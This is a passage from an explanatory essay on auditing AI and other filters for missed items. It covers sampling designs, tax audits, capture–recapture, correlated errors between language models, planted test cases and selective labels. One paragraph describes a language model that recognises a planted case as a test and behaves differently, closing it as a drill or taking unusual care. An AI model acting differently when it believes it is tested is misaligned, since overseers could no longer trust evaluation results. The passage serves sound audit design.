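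The second row is the Neyman allocation, which makes the estimate as precise as possible. It allocates labels to each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, which for rare misses is close to the square root of the miss rate. The products are 5,000 × √0.003, or 274, for the near stratum and 90,000 × √0.00011, or 949, for the deep one. More than three-quarters of the labels go to the deep stratum, despite its lower miss rate, because it is so much larger. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives a formula in which each stratum's variance is weighted by the square of its share of the pile, and the deep stratum's share is 95%.

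The Digital Services Act proposal suggests that strata with very low prevalence need few samples. That is reasonable for estimating a rate, but it can badly mislead an auditor who wants to know how many misses there are among 90,000 items.

The Neyman allocation also requires the miss rate in each stratum, which the audit is meant to measure. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes this allocation as generally infeasible for monitoring a system in use, and instead gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. Miss rates from earlier audits could serve as a rough guide, and a wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

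### Weighting by harm and by item

Some misses can do far more harm than others. To estimate total harm, the auditor replaces the 1 in the formula with the harm of each find. The best allocation then gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times its typical harm times the square root of its miss rate. Suppose 2,000 of the 95,000 discarded alerts come from servers with customer records, where a miss does 100 times as much damage as elsewhere, and the miss rate is the same throughout. The server alerts get a weight of 2,000 × 100 = 200,000, against 93,000 for the rest, so they receive about 680 of the 1,000 labels even though they make up only 2% of the discarded alerts. If the possible damage is greater still, it may be best to read all 2,000, which removes the sampling error for that stratum.

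Someone has to choose the factor of 100. A bad choice only makes a reported count of misses less precise, but it changes a reported total of harm, because that total is calculated using the factor.

Importance sampling gives each item its own chance of being selected, instead of one chance per stratum. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on evaluation when one class is extremely rare, describes it as generally better than stratification at reducing variance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, of Amazon, combine the two methods by drawing from each stratum in proportion to its size and, within it, favouring items about which the classifier was unsure. They then weight each label by the item's chance of selection under even sampling, divided by its actual chance.

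They tested the combination on six datasets. On a collection of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, its mean squared error with 100 labels was one ninth that of random sampling, which would have needed about 900 labels to match it. The gains elsewhere were smaller. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores pointed to the wrong items, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On another set of digits, the combination did worse than importance sampling alone. These gains all depend on the classifier being unsure about the items it gets wrong. The error rates ranged from 0.44% to 19%, so even the rarest errors were much more common than misses in the running example.

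### BARGAIN and the limits of adaptive sampling

An adaptive design uses early labels to decide which records to label next. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) describes one such design, BARGAIN, for processing large collections with language models. A cheap model scores every record, an expensive model labels a sample, and BARGAIN uses the labels to choose a threshold for the cheap model's scores. The user sets a target, such as 90% precision, and an acceptable chance of falling short of it, such as 10%.

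For a precision target, BARGAIN starts at the highest of about 20 candidate thresholds. It draws records above that threshold one at a time until a test confirms that their precision meets the target, then moves down to the next threshold. When the labels run out, it returns the last threshold that passed. It therefore uses almost no labels on scores far below the final threshold.

BARGAIN's test works like a series of bets that the precision is above the target. A running product starts at 1, grows when a sampled record is positive and shrinks when it is negative. If the true precision is below the target, the product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. BARGAIN can therefore check the product after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 10. This guarantee holds for samples of any size, whereas SUPG, the leading earlier method, relies on an approximation that is reliable only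 for large samples.

With an accuracy target of 90%, one version of BARGAIN avoided between 11% and 99.9% of the calls to the expensive model across eight datasets, while SUPG avoided between 1.5% and 85%. But "accuracy" here means agreement with the expensive model. In the four language-model tasks, the cheap model was GPT-4o mini and the expensive one was GPT-4o, so any mistake that both made counted as correct.

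A recall target is harder to meet because the positives that lower recall have low scores. BARGAIN's strictest version samples evenly from the whole collection and tests what share of the positives in the sample lies above each threshold. In one image collection of 50,000 records, 0.1% were positive, so a sample of 400 contained fewer than one positive on average. BARGAIN met the target there by keeping practically everything, with a precision of 0.1%. Zeighami and colleagues prove that any method that samples high scores more heavily and guarantees recall on every possible dataset must have low precision when positives are few.

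They therefore offer a relaxed version. It uses half the labels to search for a cutoff below which positives are rarer than a chosen density, 2% in the experiments, and the other half to sample above the cutoff. Precision on the image collection rose to 97.8%, and recall still met the target. But the guarantee covers only positives above the cutoff. In the running example, even the stratum just below the threshold has a miss rate of only 0.3%, so a guarantee with a 2% density would leave out all 25 misses.

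Zeighami and colleagues also tried to make the methods fail. They relabelled blocks of 100 images as positive, including the 100 with the lowest scores. SUPG then missed its recall target in more than 75% of runs, although the user had set a limit of 10%. The version of BARGAIN that samples evenly met the target throughout.

### Tax audits that also measure what they leave out

A tax office faces much the same problem as an organisation with a filter. It examines a small share of returns, and any unexamined return that understates the tax owed is a miss. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run two kinds of audit. For operational audits, it selects returns that a model scores as likely to have more tax due. For research audits, it draws a stratified random sample, at one time about 15,000 returns a year, and uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unreported overall.

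Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether a single set of audits could both bring in extra tax and support an estimate for all taxpayers. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in. It can select a few returns with the highest predictions outright. It sorts the rest into strata by predicted amount, picks a stratum with a probability that rises with the prediction, and draws a return at random within it. One setting controls how steeply the probability rises, and another guarantees every stratum a minimum chance of being picked. Because each return has a known inclusion probability, Horvitz–Thompson weights give an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers.

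Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, simulated the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year the method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year later. The table compares it with choosing at random, with always choosing the highest predictions, and with a mostly targeted selection that includes some random audits. The national estimates in the two middle rows come from the model's predictions, without Horvitz–Thompson weights.

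| Selection | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predictions plus random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

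Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection. Its estimates had almost no bias but varied a lot. Counting both, its typical error was about 25%, compared with 19% for auditing only the highest predictions and 10% for adding some random audits to those. A government that wanted the most accurate estimate for a single year would have done better with either of these other methods, even though both are biased.

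Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates unacceptable for many public uses if they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. Their case is stronger over several years, because random variation averages out and a constant bias does not. The researchers could also tell that the model-based estimates had low errors only because they had a random sample for comparison.

The IRS has since adopted a related design. It now uses AI models to select its research audits, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The annual sample had already shrunk to about 4,000 returns by tax year 2017. The new process splits it into a sample of 1,500, in which every return has a chance of selection, and a sample of 2,500 aimed at returns where an audit would probably change the tax owed a lot.

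IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain, even with better targeting. Estimates for particular groups lose the most certainty. The research audits used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for people on low wages, and now include fewer than 500. The IRS dropped its older method after tax year 2019, before evaluating the new one. By August 2025 it had documented how the models work but had paused developing a process to validate them.

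### A second filter as a detector

An auditor can also choose which discards to read by using a second filter, built differently from the first. Suppose the second filter flags 2,000 items that the first discarded, and a reviewer finds 20 misses among them. A random sample of 2,000 discards would contain about half a miss on average, so reading the flagged items finds far more misses. But this result alone shows only that the first filter made at least 20 misses.

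Capture–recapture is a method for estimating the total, including items that neither filter found. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch carries marks. Suppose A found 475 relevant items, B found 400, and 380 of these were the same. B therefore found 80% of the items that A found. If B also found 80% of all relevant items, the total is 400 / 0.8, or

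475 × 400 / 380 = 500.

The two filters found 495 different items between them, so both missed about five. This calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, assumes that B is just as likely to find an item that A missed as one that A caught. The assumption fails if some items are hard for both filters to find. The table shows how the estimate changes when the overlap rises to 395 while the true total stays at 500.

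| | Independent filters | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 380 | 395 |
| Found by A only | 95 | 80 |
| Found by B only | 20 | 5 |
| Found by neither | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 500 | 481 |
| Estimated misses by A (actually 25) | 25 | 6 |

Because the filters miss the same items, checking A against B leaves most of A's misses out of the estimate, and A's apparent recall rises from 95% to 99%.

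You can't tell from the counts whether this has happened. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every capture–recapture estimate needs an untestable assumption about the items on no list. Models that fit the observed counts equally well can give totals that differ by any amount. They advise against publishing an estimate if nobody can justify an assumption for the case at hand.

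A less drastic response is to report a range. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) does this by assuming only that the dependence between the lists is within stated limits. One measure of dependence is the odds ratio, which is B's odds of finding an item that A caught divided by its odds of finding one that A missed. With the counts from the independent case, the number of items that both filters missed is 5 times the odds ratio. If the auditor assumes an odds ratio between 1 and 10, both filters missed between 5 and 50 items, and A's recall is between 87% and 95%. The upper limit of 10 is still a judgement that the auditor can't check against the data.

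A random sample can take the place of filter B. It is independent of the first list by design, however unrepresentative that list is. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call this an anchor stream. They use it to count breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta, where hospitals reported some cases and researchers looked for others in the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives a simple estimator, which divides the number of new cases in the random sample by the sampling probability and adds the number of known cases. This estimator is often much more precise than the classical formula.

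Suppose an auditor samples 1% of all incoming items and finds one relevant item that A missed. The anchor estimate adds the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the discarded pile to the 475 items that A is known to have found, which gives 475 + 1 / 0.01 = 575. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate would also depend on how many of A's own finds were in the sample. It would be 633 with three of them and 534 with eight.

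### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The errors of two language models overlap a great deal, even when the models come from different companies, so they don't work as independent filters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so if the second filter is the best available model, it may miss the same kinds of items as the first.

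Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The differences between the models' ratings and human ratings were strongly correlated across models. Some of that correlation probably comes from the human ratings, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

Later results support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. This suggests reading every discarded item that any model flags, since a majority vote would discard a correct flag when only a few models raise it, though auditors would also have to read more false alarms.

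Confidence doesn't reliably separate shared errors from correct answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and they tended to give their shared wrong answers with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how much of the agreement was due to chance.

Multiple-choice results only partly carry over to filters. A filter has just two options, so two filters that are wrong about an item always give the same answer, and what matters is how often they are wrong about the same items. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. For the relevant items in the capture–recapture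 table, the result is 4% (5 / 120) with the independent filters and 19% (20 / 105) with those that share blind spots. An auditor can calculate this measure only for items with known answers, but a set of such items would help in choosing a second filter. A filter that uses different evidence, such as the volume of outgoing network traffic instead of the text of an alert, is more likely to fail on different items.

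### Confident errors, families of errors and adversaries

Sampling more heavily near the threshold finds fewer confident errors, which are misses with scores far below it. If all 25 misses in the example were confident errors, the sample with 700 labels near the threshold would contain 0.08 of them on average, compared with 0.26 for a simple random sample. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate would stay unbiased, but it would be zero in about 11 months out of 12. The relaxed version of BARGAIN could exclude these misses from its guarantee. A second filter would do better if it used different evidence, but not if it was confident for the same reason.

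A faulty exclusion or an unfamiliar type of attack can also produce dozens of similar misses at once. The bound from a simple random sample still holds, because it only requires the auditor to draw individual items at random. It fails if the auditor draws whole batches and treats the items as separate draws. For example, an auditor who reviews a thousand alerts from ten randomly chosen machines may learn little more than from reviewing ten alerts.

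When the sample includes one member of a family of related misses, the auditor should search the discarded pile for the others. This can turn one find into thirty, which helps a great deal in repairing the filter. The auditor must leave the extra finds out of the Horvitz–Thompson sum, because the first find's weight already accounts for unsampled items. Families are the worst case for capture–recapture, because a family that both filters miss doesn't change any of the counts.

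An adversary who learns how the auditor samples can send harmful items where the sampling rate is lowest. Suppose an attacker gets 20 malicious items into the discarded pile. With 700 labels near the threshold and 300 elsewhere, the auditor has a 95% chance of reading at least one if the items score just below the threshold, but only a 6% chance if they score very low. A simple random sample gives a 19% chance whatever their scores. Against someone who can choose any score, an even rate is the best defence, and the organisation can publish the rate as long as nobody can predict which items it will draw. Henderson and colleagues' simulation omits this problem because its taxpayers don't change their behaviour in response to audits.

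Any targeted audit still needs some random sampling. Targeting relies on a belief about where the misses are, and auditors can discover that the belief is wrong only by labeling items from the rest of the pile. In the tax simulation, making a tenth of the audits random reduced the bias of the estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%.

The equal split of labels in the earlier table is a reasonable compromise for the running example. Its sample contains about six times as many misses as a simple random sample, and its estimate is slightly more precise. The 500 random draws also give a bound that needs no assumption about the scores, although that bound, 567 misses, is twice as loose. To combine the two halves in one estimate, the auditor uses each item's chance of being drawn in at least one half, which is 10.5% near the threshold and 0.5% elsewhere.

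When the budget shrinks, auditors should cut the random part of the sample last. The IRS did this for tax year 2020, when a pandemic backlog forced it to cut its research audits. It dropped the 2,500 targeted returns and kept the 1,500 from the sample in which every return had a chance of being selected.

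## Planting known cases to test the filter

Random samples of the discarded pile require so many labels because nearly every item in them was discarded correctly. An auditor can avoid this problem by using planted cases, which are items whose right answer the auditor already knows. The auditor puts relevant ones into the incoming stream and counts how many the filter keeps.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail how a crime laboratory in Houston plants invented cases to test its analysts. For a toxicology test, staff from a separate quality division put blood with a known alcohol concentration into a standard police kit. They remove the supplier's label and fill in the form with an invented driver and a case number from the police records system. The kit then goes through the police property room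 like any other, and the division compares the analyst's report with the expected answer. The laboratory aims for planted cases to equal about 5% of each section's monthly casework. Between September 2015 and December 2018, analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests.

An organisation can test an AI filter in much the same way. The planted cases should enter where real items do, because a case fed straight to the model skips any earlier rule that might have removed it. In one Houston case, a drug sample came with a form that had a box ticked for a fingerprint check on the packaging, and both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked it. A test of the drug analysis alone would not have revealed the mistake.

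### Fifty-nine cases instead of ten thousand draws

The calculation is the same as for a clean random sample. A filter with recall r on some kind of case catches all of n independent cases of that kind with probability r^n. If it catches all 59 planted cases, its recall on such cases is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Showing recall of at least 99% with the same confidence requires it to catch all of 299 planted cases.

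In the running example, showing a recall of 95% by random sampling took about 10,300 clean draws. Suppose the filter misses 26 of the 500 relevant items. A random draw from the 95,000 discards then has a 1-in-3,650 chance of finding a miss, while the filter misses about one planted case in 19, so each planted case is about 190 times as likely to expose the fault. Random sampling needs more draws when misses are rarer among the discards. If the irrelevant items doubled and the relevant ones didn't, the number of draws needed would roughly double, but 59 planted cases would still be enough.

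Measuring recall on naturally occurring cases can be very slow. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested language models that read the transcripts of AI agents to find flaws in the agents' tests. They calculated that a usable estimate of recall needs about 100 confirmed flaws, which means reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains a flaw. They struggled to reach 100 even though they selected transcripts that the models had flagged. At the running example's prevalence of 0.5%, an auditor would have to read about 20,000 items.

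A perfect score is a strict requirement. The example filter, with a recall of exactly 95%, would miss three of 59 planted cases on average and fail about 19 times in 20. Planting more cases and allowing one or two misses gives a good filter a better chance of passing without weakening the guarantee.

| Cases planted | Misses allowed | Chance that a filter with 99% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
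| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The auditor has to choose the row before the test. Adding cases after a failure until the filter passes raises the risk of a false pass, as repeated random audits do.

### Which cases the result covers

This method takes less work because its bound applies only to cases like those planted. Suppose the 59 cases fairly represent 90% of the relevant items in the stream, and the other 10% are of a kind that nobody thought to plant. The filter might miss all of those, so its overall recall could be as low as 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%. If the planted cases represent only half of the relevant items, the lower bound drops to about 48%. Random sampling can show what share the planted cases represent if it finds enough relevant items, but planting more of the same cases cannot.

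An organisation that wants a separate guarantee for each of ten kinds of attack needs 59 cases of each, or 590 in all. If all ten guarantees must hold together with 95% confidence, dividing the error allowance by ten raises the number to 104 of each kind. The cases also have to differ. A filter that catches one phishing email will probably catch 58 light rewordings of it, so catching all 59 shows little more than catching one.

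### Building cases and checking that they look real

Past misses make realistic test cases, but they include only the misses that someone noticed, and engineers have usually repaired the filter to catch exactly those items. These cases are most useful for checking that an old fault hasn't come back.

An auditor can make new cases by editing real items. Mohl and colleagues created flaws by changing the tasks and prompts in existing benchmarks, without changing the surrounding material. They used these flaws only to develop their models and excluded them from the reported scores. Edited items can also test people. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave malicious emails a false "non-malicious" verdict and a plausible justification.

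Pairs of items that differ in one feature help explain a miss. If the filter keeps a fraudulent invoice in English and discards the same invoice in Portuguese, the language is probably responsible. A language model can produce hundreds of such variants with little effort, but a person should check them, because a rewrite may lose the detail that made the item harmful, in which case the filter would be right to discard it. The model may also write mostly variants that other language models classify easily, because language models make many of the same errors.

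The "known" answer can be wrong for other reasons too. In Houston, every unexpected result came from a mistake in preparing the case. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated it. An auditor should therefore re-examine a planted case before counting it as a miss.

To check realism, the auditor can mix planted cases with confirmed real ones and ask an experienced reviewer to tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, a reviewer who is right about half the time is doing no better than guessing. The auditor can also compare the filter's scores. If planted cases score around 0.9 and confirmed real ones around 0.5, the planted ones are too easy. Both checks are limited because the confirmed cases are mostly ones the filter caught, and the ones it missed may look different.

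### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have planted cases in daily operations for more than twenty years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should spot it, and the system then reveals that it was a test. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

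For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, because the object was in an impossible position or because no attacker would have put it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but 8% when it was in a bag.

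Screeners at the airport caught 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected images also do better on a separate certification test. The researchers recommend putting more of the projected threats in bags but keeping some in trays, so that screeners keep paying attention to trays.

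Planting also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters among similar shapes. Planting extra targets, with feedback after each, improved detection of the real ones. But when the students were looking for both T and O and every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. Airport screeners might similarly get better at detecting the threats in the image library but not others, though their task is very different. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

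An image library needs maintenance. According to GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security*, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may replace images that nearly every screener catches and reassess those that many miss. This keeps the test challenging, but a change in the hit rate may then reflect changes in the images rather than in the screeners.

The testing can also stop without anyone at headquarters noticing. The TSA switched projection off for an extended period on some new X-ray machines because of software problems. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and the agency had no process for checking that every airport had sent its data. An organisation that plants cases in several filters should list any filter with no results as untested.

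### Recognisable tests and filters tuned to pass

People do better when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories received declared and disguised tests and made more errors of both kinds on the disguised ones. *Blind testing in firearms* also warns that declared tests may inflate accuracy.

Planted cases are hard to disguise. Houston analysts recognised some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, and others because several kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Staff in the quality division responded by writing with their non-dominant hand and by using drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. The division also gives a gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a planted case and explains what gave it away, and charges a dollar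 for a wrong guess.

The TSA had similar trouble with covert tests, in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Local officials ran most of the tests and struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than the earlier results had suggested. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed after the TSA discussed it with local managers.

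An AI filter may respond to equally trivial signs, such as an invented company name or an account with no history. If these make an item look suspicious, the filter will catch planted cases more often than real ones. A language model that recognizes the item as a test might instead close it as a drill, or investigate it with unusual care. If an agent searches the logs, they also need to contain supporting evidence, because an alert about an intrusion that left no other trace looks like a false alarm. Replaying a recorded attack, as Tsegai and colleagues did, supplies that evidence. Auditors can also search an agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although finding none doesn't prove that the agent took the case as real.

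Even when planted cases look exactly like real ones, engineers can't use the cases that guided a repair to show that it worked. As with a random sample, those cases can no longer serve as a test, and neither can cases that get into the training data. The organisation therefore needs to keep some cases in reserve, preferably written by people who don't work on the filter, and use each in only one formal test.

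### Getting planted cases out again

A planted case that the filter catches can set off a real response. In 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb on her X-ray screen and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but the software didn't respond. AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown* reports that officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights.

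A planted case left in the system can be worse. In January 2010 Slovak police hid explosives in passengers' luggage to train sniffer dogs, and 90 grams flew to Dublin in the backpack of a man who knew nothing about it. Irish police arrested him three days later and released him without charge, according to DW's *Security botch-up* (2010). The head of the border police said the dog had found the package and the officer had forgotten to remove it. The Irish Times' *Slovaks say exercise 'a silly mistake'* quotes a different account from the interior ministry, in which the dog had found one of two samples before another call interrupted the exercise, and the officer forgot the second. The Slovak Spectator (2010) reported that Slovakia then banned the use of real explosives in travellers' luggage.

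In both accounts, removal depended on one person's memory. It is safer to have someone who didn't plant the cases keep a register of all of them, with the power to cancel a response at any hour. That person must also remove the cases from performance statistics, training data and the sampling frame for random audits. The Houston laboratory similarly keeps planted fingerprints out of searches of outside databases by limiting them to property and nonviolent crimes. Its examiners search prints from those cases only in a local database, where the invented suspects are registered with permission.

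Planted cases can add little to analysts' work. If the filter in the running example caught all 59 planted cases, analysts would have about 1% more items to read that month. Preparation usually takes more work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's, which covers six kinds of forensic work, needs at least two full-time staff.

### Paired tests that outsiders can run

An outsider can test a filter by sending it items and seeing what comes back. In a paired or correspondence test of hiring, researchers send an employer two equally strong invented applications that differ in one feature, such as the applicant's age or a name that suggests an ethnic group. They randomise which application carries which feature and record the replies. A rejected applicant to the tutoring company iTutorGroup ran an informal version by reapplying with a later birth date.

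The evidence comes from pairs in which the two applications get different replies. Suppose researchers send 200 pairs, and employers invite both applicants or neither in 170 of them. In the other 30, the younger applicant gets the only invitation 22 times and the older one 8 times. If age made no difference, each of these 30 results would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

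Detecting small differences takes many more applications. If employers invite 10% of one group and 8% of the other, researchers need about 3,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, assuming the two replies in a pair are unrelated. If the replies tend to agree, researchers need fewer pairs.

A paired test measures unequal treatment but gives little information about recall, because a filter that rejects nearly every suitable applicant, whatever their age, would pass. The researchers also see only the employer's reply, so they can't tell whether software or a recruiter made the decision.

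Invented job applications take up recruiters' time and could take an interview slot from a real applicant, so testers should decline invitations quickly. The applications may also breach a site's terms of use or, in some places, the law. Outsiders have fewer ways to test filters in other fields. To test a bank's money-laundering filter, they would have to move money in ways that look criminal, and testing a moderation filter could mean showing harmful posts to real users. The bank itself can insert invented transactions into its monitoring system without moving any money, and the platform can run a test post through its filter without publishing it.

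## When the truth appears only later, or only if the item is let through

Planted cases work because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. But nobody knows whether a rejected job applicant would have done the job well or a refused borrower would have repaid the loan, because the rejection prevents either from happening. Similarly, a hospital may never learn that a patient was ill if no doctor ordered the test that could have shown it.

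This is the problem of selective labels, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised for machine learning in 2017, using bail decisions. A judge who jails a defendant before trial can't find out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble, so court records contain outcomes only for defendants judges released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used such records in 2018 to compare an algorithm with judges. Medical researchers call the problem verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed it in 1983.

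### How checking only flagged cases inflates recall

Verification bias arises when the result of a screening test influences who gets the definitive test. Suppose 10,000 patients take a screening test and 200 of them are ill. The test flags 1,000 patients, including 120 of the ill ones, so its recall is 60%. The table shows the recall a hospital would calculate under four policies for ordering the definitive test.

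| Who gets the definitive test | Ill patients found among the flagged | Ill patients found among the unflagged | Measured recall | Recall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 120 | 80 | 60% | not needed |
| Flagged patients only | 120 | 0 | 100% | impossible |
| 90% of the flagged, a random 5% of the rest | 108 | 4 | 96% | 60% |
| 90% of the flagged, 5% of the rest chosen by symptoms | 108 | 20 | 84% | 23% |

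If doctors check only flagged patients, measured recall is 100% no matter how many ill patients the screening test missed. Checking a few of the others barely changes this, as the third row shows. The usual correction divides each count by the share of that group that doctors checked. Auditors use the same weighting by inclusion probability for stratified samples. The corrected counts are 108 / 0.9 = 120 and 4 / 0.05 = 80, which give the right recall.

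In the fourth row, doctors use symptoms to decide which unflagged patients to test, and find 20 of the 80 who are ill. The correction divides those 20 by 5%, as if the tested patients had been chosen at random, which gives an estimate of 400 misses and a recall of 23%. The uncorrected figure is too high and the corrected one is far too low. The hospital can't tell from the counts alone whether its situation matches the third row or the fourth.

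### Training on the filter's own decisions

An organisation that trains its filter on such records passes the gap on to the next version. Suppose a lender's model overrates one group of borrowers and underrates another. The lender approves the overrated borrowers, sees the defaults and lowers their scores. It refuses the underrated borrowers, so it never sees repayments that could raise their scores. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same loop in AI systems where a fast component selects which candidate interactions to execute. In the worst case, the component scores a candidate too low and suppresses it, so nobody observes the outcome and the score stays wrong.

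More data doesn't help if it all comes from one side of the threshold. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a range of models accept only one kind of person, and everyone of that kind has a good outcome. A decision-maker who retrained on the new data every month would still see only successes from that group.

Some hiring software relies on assumptions about how rejected applicants would have done. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes two common practices: training the model to predict whether a recruiter would interview the applicant, and recording every applicant who got no interview as a failure. Either way, the model learns to copy past rejections, including the mistaken ones. An audit against the same records would count those mistakes as correct discards.

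### A heart model that ranked untested patients backwards

Selective labels can do more damage than leaving a blind spot. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome. This group of conditions includes heart attacks. Doctors confirm the syndrome by catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries, but only in patients they already suspect of having it.

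The data came from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. In 2,437 visits the patient had catheterisation within ten days, and in 65,854 the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or a bypass operation. The untested patients had no diagnosis, so the researchers checked whether the models' scores predicted major cardiac events in the next 30 days. Such events followed 12.7% of the untested visits.

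Among catheterised patients, the models ranked someone who received a stent or bypass above someone who didn't 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among untested patients, they ranked someone who went on to have a cardiac event above someone who didn't 38% to 48% of the time. A hospital that used the scores to choose which of these untested patients to test would have done worse than if it had chosen at random.

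The likely reason is that doctors catheterise a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Many of the tested patients with normal-looking ECGs are therefore ill, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal one as a warning sign. Most untested patients with normal ECGs gave doctors no such cause for worry.

Schubert and colleagues then trained models for separate conditions on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had their arteries X-rayed, and applied them to the untested patients. The models for three categories of heart attack ranked the right patient first 68% to 71% of the time. The model for unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart that can leave the ECG normal, did so 31% of the time. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it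 scored highest. Selective testing may not fully explain this, because the model also ranked the first hospital's catheterised patients the wrong way round, though less badly.

The 30-day events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, since some missed patients have no event and some events have other causes. But the three original models also did worse than chance at predicting deaths. In a simulation of the same mechanism, the researchers gave more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. This didn't improve the ranking when the weights used only the ECG, but the ranking recovered when they also used the other information doctors relied on to decide whom to test, which real records often lack.

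### Repairs that use existing data

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) sets out two assumptions that this kind of weighting needs. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded attributes, those the decision-maker rejected would have done as well as those who got through. This fails if the decision-maker used "soft information", such as an unrecorded impression from an interview. The second is overlap, meaning that people with any given attributes have some chance of approval. Without it, some rejected people have no approved counterparts to stand in for them.

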